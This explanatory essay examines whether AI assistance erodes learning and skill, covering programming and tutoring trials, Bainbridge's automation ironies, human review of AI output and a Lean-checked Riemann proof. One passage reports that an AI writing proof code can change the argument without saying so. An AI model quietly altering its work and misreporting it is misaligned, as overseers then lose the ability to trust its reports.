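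According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The "17 percent" in the Turkish study was a share of the textbook group's score. Measured that way, the programmers' gap is larger, between a fifth and a quarter.

The AI group gained little speed in return, finishing about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Some people spent so long writing questions to the assistant, up to 11 minutes in total, that they lost whatever time it saved them. The AI did help people finish, since everyone with it completed the second task and four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

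The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so programmers had to understand Trio to get past them. This is learning by doing, as in Lambda's example of the programmer who finds a bug without AI.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six groups by how they had used it:

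| How they used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
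| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people in the first three rows learned much less than those who worked without AI, and those in the next two rows learned about as much. The two who did best started by having the AI write the code, like the people in the first row, but then asked questions until they understood it. The slowest group learned the least, so spending longer on a task evidently isn't enough. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it.

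These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI. Someone who already understands programming well may be more likely to ask about concepts, and would probably do better on the quiz anyway. The table is a good source of ideas about how to use AI, but only the comparison between the two randomly chosen halves shows cause and effect.

The experiment's beginners were also unusual. More than half of the programmers had at least seven years' experience, so they were new to the library but not to programming. They earned a flat fee and were told to work as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to learn, although many employers also ask for speed. The researchers expect agents to do more harm than the chat assistant, because using an agent takes even less effort. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

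The researchers also had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In an early pilot, 35 percent of the programmers who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings in the next pilot only lowered this to about 25 percent.

### Practice over several years

Most skills take years to learn, so an hour-long experiment can't show what happens over that time. To look at a longer period, Yao studied the records of 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on puzzles and compete in rated contests. The records run from 2018 to 2025, starting before AI coding assistants existed.

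Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for signs that AI use would probably leave in someone's practice: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries after a failure. Some of the users had also reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, for university teams, or the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school pupils. Both contests supervise competitors in person and ban AI, and competitors must qualify for the finals in earlier rounds.

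Among users who hadn't reached these finals, those whose practice looked more like AI use improved less. A typical difference in practice style (one standard deviation) was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of 300. The finalists showed no clear relation. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot came out in mid-2021. Among finalists in the university contest who had started competing since then, those whose practice shifted more towards the AI pattern were on teams that solved slightly more problems without AI.

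Yao's explanation is that some people have the AI solve the puzzle for them, while others keep working at it and use the AI for hints and checks. The two groups' practice records can look identical. But most of the first group don't get through the qualifying rounds, so the finalists who practise with AI are mainly people it has helped.

The explanation fits the experiments, but the data give it only modest support. Practice had been drifting gradually towards the pattern attributed to AI use, with no jump when ChatGPT came out. AI should have helped most on the easiest problems, but the newest users solved no more of these at the first attempt than users who had started before 2019. Their biggest lead was on fairly hard problems. The contrast with the finalists also depends on how active users had to be. When Yao loosened that rule, the finalists whose practice looked more like AI use improved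 less too. The encouraging result from the university contest rests on 67 people, and a typical difference between them corresponded to about a sixth of a problem, while the average team solved nearly five.

Even if the explanation is right, the qualifying rounds may only show who has been learning. Yao can't tell whether the rounds also lead anyone to practise properly, and a company that bars job applicants from using AI in its tests would face the same uncertainty.

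### Workers who kept part of the gain

Customer service agents seem to have learned from an AI that gave them answers outright. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents whose employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that recommended replies to customers. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in speed and quality, while the best agents got slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

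Those results are from when the assistant was working, but it sometimes went down. According to Yao, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster during these outages than they had before they got it. So they kept some of the gain without the assistant, the opposite of what happened to the Turkish students with the open chatbot.

The difference may be that the workers still had to read the customer's problem, decide whether to send the recommended reply and deal with the response. The same problems also kept coming up, so each recommendation could serve as a worked example from a good colleague. A student who copies the answer to a maths problem moves on to the next one without seeing what happens when the answer is used. But speed at routine chats doesn't show how well the workers would handle a problem that was new to both them and the AI.

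Shen and Tamkin describe a study in which other workers, consultants without technical training, kept much less skill. They could do data science tasks with AI but not after they lost it. The study's researchers compared the AI to an "exoskeleton", which strengthens its wearer only while it is on.

Chess is a more encouraging case. Players who trained with chess computers gained roughly 11 rating points a year, according to research Yao summarises, and most of the gain went to weaker players. The computer took the place of the opponent, so the players still had to find their own moves, and they knew they couldn't use it in a tournament.

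### Trials of AI tutors

Companies and universities have also built AI tutors, and several trials in 2026 measured whether people learn from them. The trials report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out students' scores are. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move an average student ahead of about 60 percent of the others.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that gain from a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 classrooms. In half of the classrooms, teachers were to use the Gemini chatbot's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. The true gain could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly twice the estimate. Google, which makes Gemini, equates the estimated gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That implies students there typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard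 deviations in a year, so the tutor may have helped so much because they were otherwise learning slowly. Students who were already stronger gained the most.

Gains were much smaller in Tennessee. Oreopoulos and Low (2026, *One Click Away*) ran a two-year trial in 18 middle schools there, where students who were behind in maths practised on the learning site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The tutor gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. These students gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year more than students in the usual remedial sessions, many of whom used other maths software. Oreopoulos and Low estimated a gain of 0.14 standard deviations from a full year of taking part.

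Khanmigo may have contributed little to even these gains, which were about what one would expect from earlier research on Khan Academy without AI. Almost all the students tried the tutor, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the issue is that most students don't use Khanmigo as a tutor.

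Results with university students were more encouraging. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that AI tools instructors designed for their own courses raised exam scores by 0.32 standard deviations. Students mostly took these exams in person with pen and paper. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. Both gains count as learning and can't be explained by AI doing the exam.

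### What makes the difference

In the studies that found harm, the harm mostly came from asking AI for answers. The Turkish students with the open chatbot usually asked for the solution, and the programmers who had AI write their code learned least. Hints protected the Turkish students, and explanations may have protected the programmers. But a tutor that gives only hints can't help students who don't ask for any, as happened in Tennessee. The customer service agents also apparently learned from complete answers.

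AI probably harms learning when people stop thinking. This is hard to act on because teachers can't see whether a student is thinking, but they can choose an AI tutor that withholds answers.

It may also help to try a problem before turning to the AI. The weaker third graders in the calculator experiment learned more by working out the answers themselves. Yao recommends the same order for AI, drawing on research into diagnosis. However, in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), students who could use an AI tutor throughout did better than those who had to read on their own first. The experiment compared these two groups with a third that had only a textbook, and all 334 university students were preparing for an exam. Access to a tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations.

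Both findings could be right, because reading a chapter is different from attempting a problem. A student who gets lost early in a chapter may get more from an immediate explanation than from struggling through the rest. The students in the reading study were also preparing for an exam with a reward for doing well, and they seem to have kept reading even when they could have relied on the tutor.

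That suggests learners also need to expect a test without AI. This would explain why chess players and Yao's finalists could practise with computers and still improve. It would also fit Cordasco's view that bad marking, rather than AI, is to blame when students fail to learn. But the Turkish students had an exam without AI at the end of every session that counted towards their grades, and most of those with the open chatbot still kept asking it for answers in all four sessions.

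Their practice scores also counted towards their grades, so copying raised their grades immediately. A school could fix that by not marking practice. Correcting the students' belief that they were learning as much as everyone else would be harder, because people who believe that have no reason to change how they study. A test without AI could correct the belief, but only if students see the result and connect it with how they practised. Cordasco's third premise, that people who still need a skill will learn it, does not account for this problem.

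Prior skill is the least settled of the conditions. In an experiment by Autor and colleagues that Yao describes, patent lawyers worked with AI for three months and then did a task without it. The senior lawyers outperformed colleagues who had never had the AI. The juniors did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly, which may be because some learned from the AI while others let it do the work. In Sierra Leone, the stronger students also gained the most. Perhaps people need to know something about a subject before they can ask good questions or notice what is interesting in an answer.

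But chess computers helped weaker players more, and programmers learning Trio with AI scored lower on average than those without it at every level of experience. Bastani and colleagues also found little evidence that the open chatbot harmed some kinds of student more than others. Knowledge of the particular thing being learned may matter more than years in the job. A senior lawyer may benefit from AI because they know patent law, but a senior programmer has no such advantage with a library they have never seen.

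*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no reliable differences in the effect of AI by subject, length of study, type of task or AI model. These categories don't separate AI that gives hints from AI that gives answers, so the result doesn't rule out a difference between the two. But it is a reason not to choose an AI tool by its brand or by how advanced its model is.

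A simpler explanation for much of the disagreement is that the studies compare AI with different things. In *StudentBench*, the students without a tutor got no extra teaching, so even a mediocre AI tutor might have looked good. In Sierra Leone, the AI replaced some ordinary lessons in schools where progress was slow. In the Turkish experiment, every class had the same lesson from a teacher, and the open chatbot replaced the students' own attempts at the problems.

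## Whether judging a tool's work requires the skill of doing it

The programmers who learned Trio with AI fell furthest behind the others on questions about finding errors. That is bad news for anyone who plans to let AI write the code and make a living by checking it. The supervision argument, which extends this worry to any delegated task, has four premises:

1. The tool makes mistakes, so someone has to judge its output.
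2. Judging the output takes the skill of producing it.
3. People keep a skill only by practising it.
4. People who delegate a task stop practising it.

If all four are true, people who delegate a task slowly lose the ability to tell whether the tool did it well, and people who never learned the task never had that ability.

Premise 1 is true of AI on most work, but not of a calculator. Premises 3 and 4 are roughly right, though pilots keep some skills much longer than others, and someone who delegates most of a job may get enough practice from the rest. Most of the disagreement is about premise 2.

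### Operators riding on old skills

Bainbridge made this argument about operators of automated industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), decades before ChatGPT. A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable automates as much as possible, but still leaves them the tasks that the designer couldn't automate. These usually include watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong.

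An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots one way and then the other. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has only watched the plant for years may handle it like a beginner. Such an operator also can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. And they have to take over just when something unusual is happening, which calls for more skill than normal running.

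The operators of 1983 had mostly run their plants by hand before automation. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" those skills, which later operators wouldn't have. In 2025, a senior engineer at Anthropic described being in the same position as those early operators. The engineer mostly used Claude where they already knew what the answer should look like, because they had learned software engineering "the hard way". They thought someone earlier in their career would need deliberate effort to keep improving and not just accept whatever the model produced.

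Anthropic uses the term "paradox of supervision" for the risk that using Claude wears away the skills needed to supervise it. One of its security engineers described Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", as a talented junior's idea might be. Only someone with experience would have seen the problem. The example is suggestive, but an interviewer can only hear about the dangerous proposals that somebody caught. Other engineers at the company weren't worried. One said that Claude still made them think problems through, and another said that they had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code well.

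Even an operator who keeps the skill may not notice that anything is wrong. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Requiring a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the same problem among people who supervise AI agents. When an agent keeps asking for permission, its user develops "approval fatigue" and stops paying attention to what they are approving. They also describe experienced developers who trusted that an agent would follow its stated plan, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These developers knew how to write code, so the skill may be necessary for good supervision, but it isn't enough.

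Bainbridge's most serious objection is to supervision itself. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure that it is deciding well. The computer works too fast and uses too much information for the operator to check each decision as it happens, so the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. It is unclear why human judgment should be good enough to approve a decision that it wasn't good enough to make. Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task". More practice wouldn't make it possible, because practice can maintain an operator's skill, but that doesn't help if the computer is already better than the operator was at their best.

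### Editors, coaches and critics

Cordasco rejects premise 2. A football coach is often a mediocre player, he says, a good editor can explain exactly what is wrong with a novel without being able to write one, and critics have better taste than their own work would show. He accepts that producing something is one way of learning to judge it, since someone working out a proof has to weigh every step. But he thinks students could learn instead by judging the machine's proofs, with a teacher correcting them when they judge badly.

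Cordasco's examples show that a judge needn't be as good at the task as the person being judged, but not that anyone can learn to judge without doing the task at all. A mediocre player has still played a lot of football. An editor who couldn't write a novel still writes all the time, and often repairs the author's sentences. The critic is probably his best example, since plenty of film critics have never made a film. But it is hard to say how good a critic's judgment is, because a critic's mistakes have no obvious consequences. Cordasco offers no evidence that people who have only practised judging do it as well as people who have also practised producing.

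Editors and coaches rely on someone else to fix the faults they find. An editor says that the third chapter drags, and the novelist rewrites it. A person supervising AI can often do the same by telling the AI what is wrong and asking for another version. This fails when the AI can't fix the problem, or when the person can tell that something is wrong but not what it is. Noticing a fault, finding its cause and correcting it are separate abilities, and the last is very close to doing the task.

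Research on control rooms gives Cordasco some support. Bainbridge reports that simple pictures of a control panel are enough to teach trainees to recognise faults that show up in a steady reading, without having them run a plant. Trainees need a moving simulator to learn to recognise faults that appear as changes over time, and practice at recognising known faults doesn't prepare them for unknown ones or teach them which action to take. By analogy, a law firm could probably teach a trainee to spot invented citations without having them write briefs for years, but it would be much harder to teach them to notice that a brief relies on the wrong argument.

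Studies of AI offer only hints. The customer service agents who were given the AI's suggested replies, and the two programmers who questioned the AI about its Trio code, may have learned partly by judging its output. But the agents were already dealing with customers, and everyone in the Trio experiment could already program, so neither group learned to judge from nothing.

Cordasco and Bainbridge agree more than they first appear to, since both call for feedback. Bainbridge says that people gain working knowledge of a plant only by using what they know and seeing whether it works, and Cordasco wants someone to correct students' bad judgments. A teacher can easily give students ten proofs, three of which contain errors, and mark their judgments of which are sound. Such feedback is much rarer at work, where a reviewer who approves a flawed contract may never learn of the mistake.

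An employer could plant known errors in the AI's output and tell reviewers which ones they missed. Bainbridge advises against making a control system fail more often just to keep its operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Some reviewers might benefit from trusting AI a little less, but reviewers who expect planted errors may also start changing things that were right.

### Seventeen million lines that nobody read

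Some work is easy to check even for people who could never have done it. Someone who buys a key from a locksmith only has to try it in the door. Mathematicians apply the same idea in formal proofs. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that every step of a formal proof has been checked against the basic rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics. A computer usually has to do the checking because there are so many steps.

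On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that no paper accompanied it because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

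Nobody read all of that or needed to. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main mathematics library, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checking programs had accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original couldn't have interfered.

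People still had to confirm that the computer had checked the right statement. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had explained why a few days earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes this in two lines of Lean that look right and compile without errors. But Lean treats 0 as a natural number, so the two lines also cover the case where a, b and c are all 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. The computer accepts it as well formed, but a mathematician who knows Lean would see the mistake.

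That slip is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A true statement that isn't the promised one is more likely to mislead. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts about 38 whose accompanying Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One of the papers claims to settle a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. Someone who heard that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have believed that the computer had checked the main result.

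Mathlib already contained the correct statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The communities put that statement in its own file and used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran further checks at the University of Waterloo and explained in words why the Lean theorems match the hypothesis.

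None of these people could have proved the Riemann hypothesis, yet they could establish that somebody else had. Premise 2 is therefore false as a general rule. They did need enough number theory to recognise the hypothesis and enough Lean to read it. That is a much smaller skill than proving the hypothesis, but people could lose it too, and some statements require more of it. A current attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, takes more than 10,000 lines of Lean on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the theorem that classifies the finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. When Buzzard posted, he hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of those definitions carefully. He says the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system managed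 to prove the theorem.

Checking a formal proof also doesn't show that the written argument accompanying it is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compare the Lean and written versions of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow and conclude that they don't correspond. An AI that has to produce code that compiles can change the argument without saying so. So a student who wants to learn the method from the written proof still needs someone who can follow it.

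The same goes for anyone who wants to understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Rubinstein wrote a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The guide had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still depended on thirteen intermediate claims that it stated without proof. Mathematicians can be sure the hypothesis is true without yet knowing which of the proof's ideas will be useful elsewhere, and judging that will probably take people who work in the field.

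### Work that people have to grade by hand

Few jobs have anything like Lean. Programmers come closest with automated tests, but a test covers only the cases somebody thought of. The engineers Anthropic interviewed seem to choose what to delegate with this limit in mind. They gave Claude tasks they could check at a glance, and one called it "absolutely amazing" for work that took much less effort to check than to create. More than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

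Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that most benchmarks stick to tasks with easily graded answers, which is one reason a model's scores can be far better than its work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, instead tested models on hard-to-check jobs that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard it expects of people. This took much more effort than running an ordinary benchmark. In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

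Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models in November, and none met the standard on any task either. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's combined index of benchmarks, but Fable 5.2 did 17 percentage points better when staff graded their work by hand. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and have trouble picking out the most important findings.

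Faults like these are hard to see because nothing on the page is false. A report that buries its main finding still reads well, and readers notice the problem only if they know what the main finding should have been. An AI grader may not help much, since the models in Hong's tests rated their own output above better work by people.

This is strong evidence for premise 2, though it doesn't prove it. The graders do this work themselves, and they found faults that the benchmarks had missed. But they graded against a written list of requirements, and perhaps someone who had never planned a research project could have applied the same list. Epoch could test this by giving the outputs and the list to people without that experience. If their grades were similar, only the people who write the lists would need the skill.

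People may also fail to realise that they can't check an answer. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, gave students and staff at a German institute four maths problems, which most of them tackled with ChatGPT's help. About 95 percent got the easiest one right and 48 percent the hardest. On the hardest, the share who thought they were right was about 35 percentage points higher than the share who were. The final round had only 23 participants and there was no group without AI, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the supervision argument.

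### What happens when people review AI answers

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which people work with an AI's advice, and the results should worry anyone who regards a human reviewer as a safeguard. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 of them in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* In almost all of them, the person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI.

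The two tasks that Appiah mentions, telling birds apart and spotting fake hotel reviews, come from this research, and the figures explain a good deal:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so the difference in results came from the people. Out of every 1,000 bird pictures, the AI would get 270 wrong, and the people must have corrected at least 170 of those to reach 90 percent. Out of every 1,000 hotel reviews, they must have changed at least 40 of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones.

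Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it. Across all the experiments, the person and the AI together did better than either alone when the person was stronger at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Explaining the AI's answer or showing its confidence level made no reliable difference.

This supports premise 2, since people who were good at a task were good at reviewing it. But it is a problem for the conclusion that people should therefore keep their skills up. According to these results, a reviewer has to be better than the AI, and maintaining a skill won't achieve that if the AI is already better at it. Someone who is worse than the AI overall might still be a useful reviewer if they knew exactly which kinds of question they were better at, but the people judging hotel reviews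 evidently didn't know this.

Those experiments ended in 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. The same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) has since analysed 420 papers on generative AI and reports the same pattern in *AutoAnalysis*. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by about half a standard deviation, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by about a third of a standard deviation. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task.

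AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for the new analysis, so the researchers had to review AI output themselves. They checked 30 papers at each stage and had an AI model from another company check more. They warn that the two AIs could miss the same errors, and that they checked too few papers themselves to measure how often the agents were wrong.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, accounts for some of these losses. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine didn't flag. Laziness seems to play a part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. Participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, and people who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer.

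The evidence is mixed on whether skill protects people from accepting a tool's mistakes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, describes earlier research on whether inexperience worsens automation bias as inconclusive. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on an easy case, an estimated 8 percent of cadets followed it, compared with 18 percent of the public. But people who had done better in the practice round were no less likely to follow the wrong advice, so something other than skill at the task probably protected the cadets.

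Experts can also trust a tool too little. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and people with no tutoring experience judged, with an AI's help, whether tutors' replies to students were correct. The novices mostly followed the AI, even when it was wrong, but this made them more accurate overall because it was usually right. The experienced tutors sometimes rejected correct advice, and they did no better with the AI than the AI did alone.

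Reviewers can improve with the right procedure. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people relied on AI less blindly if they had to decide for themselves before seeing its answer. Explanations also helped, but only where checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem. The drawback of deciding first is that people have to do the task they wanted to delegate, but this gives them practice that, according to premise 4, they would otherwise lose.

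### When a reviewer makes a good tool worse

Real reviewers sometimes turn correct results into wrong ones, which the earlier calculation for a worker checking 1,000 AI results a year did not include. These mistakes matter more as the tool gets better.

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A reviewer spots half of the 100 errors and fixes 80 percent of those, which adds 40 correct answers. The reviewer also changes 2 percent of the 900 correct answers to wrong ones, which loses 18. The final score is 92.2 percent, so the review improved on the AI's 90 percent. If the reviewer instead spoils 5 percent of the correct answers, that loses 45, and the final score is 89.5 percent, lower than if nobody had reviewed the answers.

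In general, a review raises accuracy only when

share of answers wrong × share of errors spotted × share of those fixed > share of answers right × share of right answers spoiled.

As the AI improves, the number of errors left to fix shrinks towards zero, while the number of correct answers the reviewer could spoil hardly changes. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, it makes ten errors in 1,000 answers, and this reviewer fixes four of them. To raise the score, the reviewer must spoil fewer than four of the 990 correct answers, or about 0.4 percent. A reviewer who still spoils 2 percent would lower the score from 99 to 97.4 percent, even though the same care improved the weaker AI's score.

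The table gives the largest share of correct answers that a reviewer can spoil before the review does more harm than good. The second column is for the reviewer in the example, who fixes 40 percent of all errors. The third column is for a more skilled reviewer, who spots 90 percent of errors and fixes 90 percent of those, or 81 percent of all errors.

| AI accuracy | Reviewer who fixes 40% of errors | Reviewer who fixes 81% of errors |
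|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 20% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 9% |
| 97% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.04% | 0.08% |

A reviewer improves an AI's work only if they fix more errors than they introduce. This limits the share of correct answers they can wrongly change. Doubling the share of errors they fix only doubles that limit, while raising the AI's accuracy from 90 to 99 percent cuts it by a factor of about eleven. A better tool therefore needs either a much more skilled reviewer or none. Bainbridge similarly concluded in 1983 that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training, because operators so rarely have to step in.

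Chess programs now play best without a human reviewing their moves. For some years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, a person and a computer together could still beat a computer alone. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an open tournament for such teams, ahead of grandmasters. Chess programs have since become so strong that a player who overrules one will nearly always make the move worse.

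But chess makes it unusually easy to test whether a person still helps the program, because the program can play with and without them and someone can count the wins. Hardly anyone runs the equivalent test at work, and even researchers often don't. Of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, only 171 came with a measurement of the AI working alone. The rest can show that the AI helped the person, but not whether the person helped the AI.

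Removing the reviewer isn't always an option, either. Mitchell and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight to reduce AI's risks. Accuracy may also be the wrong measure, because it counts every error equally. A hospital would accept 20 needless changes to the wording of its letters if the reviewer also caught four wrong drug doses.

A company can avoid much of the damage by letting the reviewer question answers but not change them. With the 99 percent AI, the reviewer in the example would question five of the ten errors and about 20 correct answers. If an expert then settled all 25 correctly, accuracy would rise to 99.5 percent. The reviewer would need only modest skill, and one expert could serve dozens of reviewers. But the expert would have to be better than the AI on the cases that are hardest to judge, and would need some way to maintain that skill.

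## Who pays to keep human skill in reserve

People need practice to be able to overrule the AI, or to do the job when it is down. Practice usually means doing work that the AI would have done faster or better, so an employer gives up some output now to have a skilled person later. Learning by doing is therefore an investment, though no company records it in its accounts.

Programmers used to get practice from work their employer needed done anyway, but now a junior programmer might spend a week on a bug that an agent could have fixed in minutes. The employer pays for that week, though much of the benefit may go to the programmer, who can ask for higher pay, or to the next company that hires them.

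The economist Gary Becker worked out in 1962 who would pay for training. He distinguished general training, which is useful to many employers, from firm-specific training, which is useful to only one. Learning to debug Python is general, while learning a company's own billing system is specific. In a competitive market, a company that pays for general training gets nothing back, because it then has to raise the worker's wage to match what competitors would offer. Workers therefore pay for general training themselves, by accepting lower wages while they learn, and share the cost of specific training with the company. (Real companies do pay for some general training, partly because changing jobs is difficult and pay doesn't rise in step with skill.)

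Most skills in the deskilling debate are general. A junior may accept low pay to learn to read code, but an experienced engineer is unlikely to take a pay cut to keep a skill they already have.

### A model of the human fallback

In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) use a mathematical model to study how much a firm will spend on keeping its workers' skills. The firm has an AI that does the task better than the worker. It chooses the worker's level of "engagement", from 0, where the AI does everything whenever it is working, to 1, where as much of the work as possible goes through the worker. More engagement therefore means less output today.

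In the model, AI can improve in two ways. Capability is how good its output is when it works, and reliability is how often it works. When the AI fails, the worker does the task alone.

The worker's skill then changes from one period to the next:

change in skill = gap × share of the time the AI works × [engagement × (learning rate × failure rate + erosion rate) − erosion rate].

The gap is the AI's capability minus the worker's skill. With no engagement, the worker's skill erodes. With enough engagement it grows, because the worker sees good output when the AI works and gets practice when it fails. Skill holds steady when

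engagement = erosion rate ÷ (learning rate × failure rate + erosion rate).

If the learning rate is 1 and the erosion rate is 0.3, a worker whose AI fails 20 percent of the time needs an engagement of 60 percent to maintain their skill, and one whose AI fails 10 percent of the time needs 75 percent. A more reliable AI gives the worker less practice, so the firm has to work harder to preserve a skill it needs less often.

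This two-year example uses invented numbers that are not from the paper. A worker and an AI handle 1,000 tasks a year. The AI is unavailable for 20 percent of tasks and gets 90 percent of the rest right, while the worker alone gets 65 percent right. The learning and erosion rates are the same as before. Full engagement lowers the quality of the AI's output by 8 percent of the gap between it and the worker's level. In the second year, the firm leaves everything to the AI whenever it is available, because there is no later year to prepare for.

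| | Year 1 left to the AI | Worker fully engaged in year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done correctly in year 1 | 850 | 834 |
| Worker's unaided accuracy in year 2 | 59% | 69% |
| Tasks done correctly in year 2 | 838 | 858 |
| Total | 1,688 | 1,692 |

The firm gives up 16 tasks in the first year and gains 20 in the second, so engagement leaves it four tasks ahead. If the more skilled worker's pay rises by more than the value of those four tasks, the firm loses money. If the worker might leave, the firm has to be at least 80 percent sure that they will stay to break even, even without a pay rise. If the AI's failure rate falls to 10 percent in the second year, the gain shrinks to ten tasks, fewer than the 16 given up, and the firm should let the skill lapse.

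### What happens when workers can leave

Singh and colleagues first consider a firm whose workers can't leave. The firm engages its least skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn and their pay rises least as they improve. It stops once they are good enough to cover for the AI, because more skill would cost more in wages than it is worth. The firm also spends less on skill if it expects the AI to become more reliable. A more capable AI doesn't change this decision, because the worker's skill matters only when the AI isn't working.

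In the next version of the model, workers choose between two identical firms that pay the same market wage for a given level of skill. The firms can't compete on pay, so they compete by offering jobs in which people learn. This gives them a reason to engage workers that is separate from needing them to cover for the AI. The reason is strongest for skilled workers who are nearly as good as the AI, since engaging them reduces output only slightly and extra skill raises their future pay the most. A firm may therefore switch from training its weakest workers to training its strongest. A more capable AI now increases engagement because workers have more to learn, while a more reliable one can increase or decrease it.

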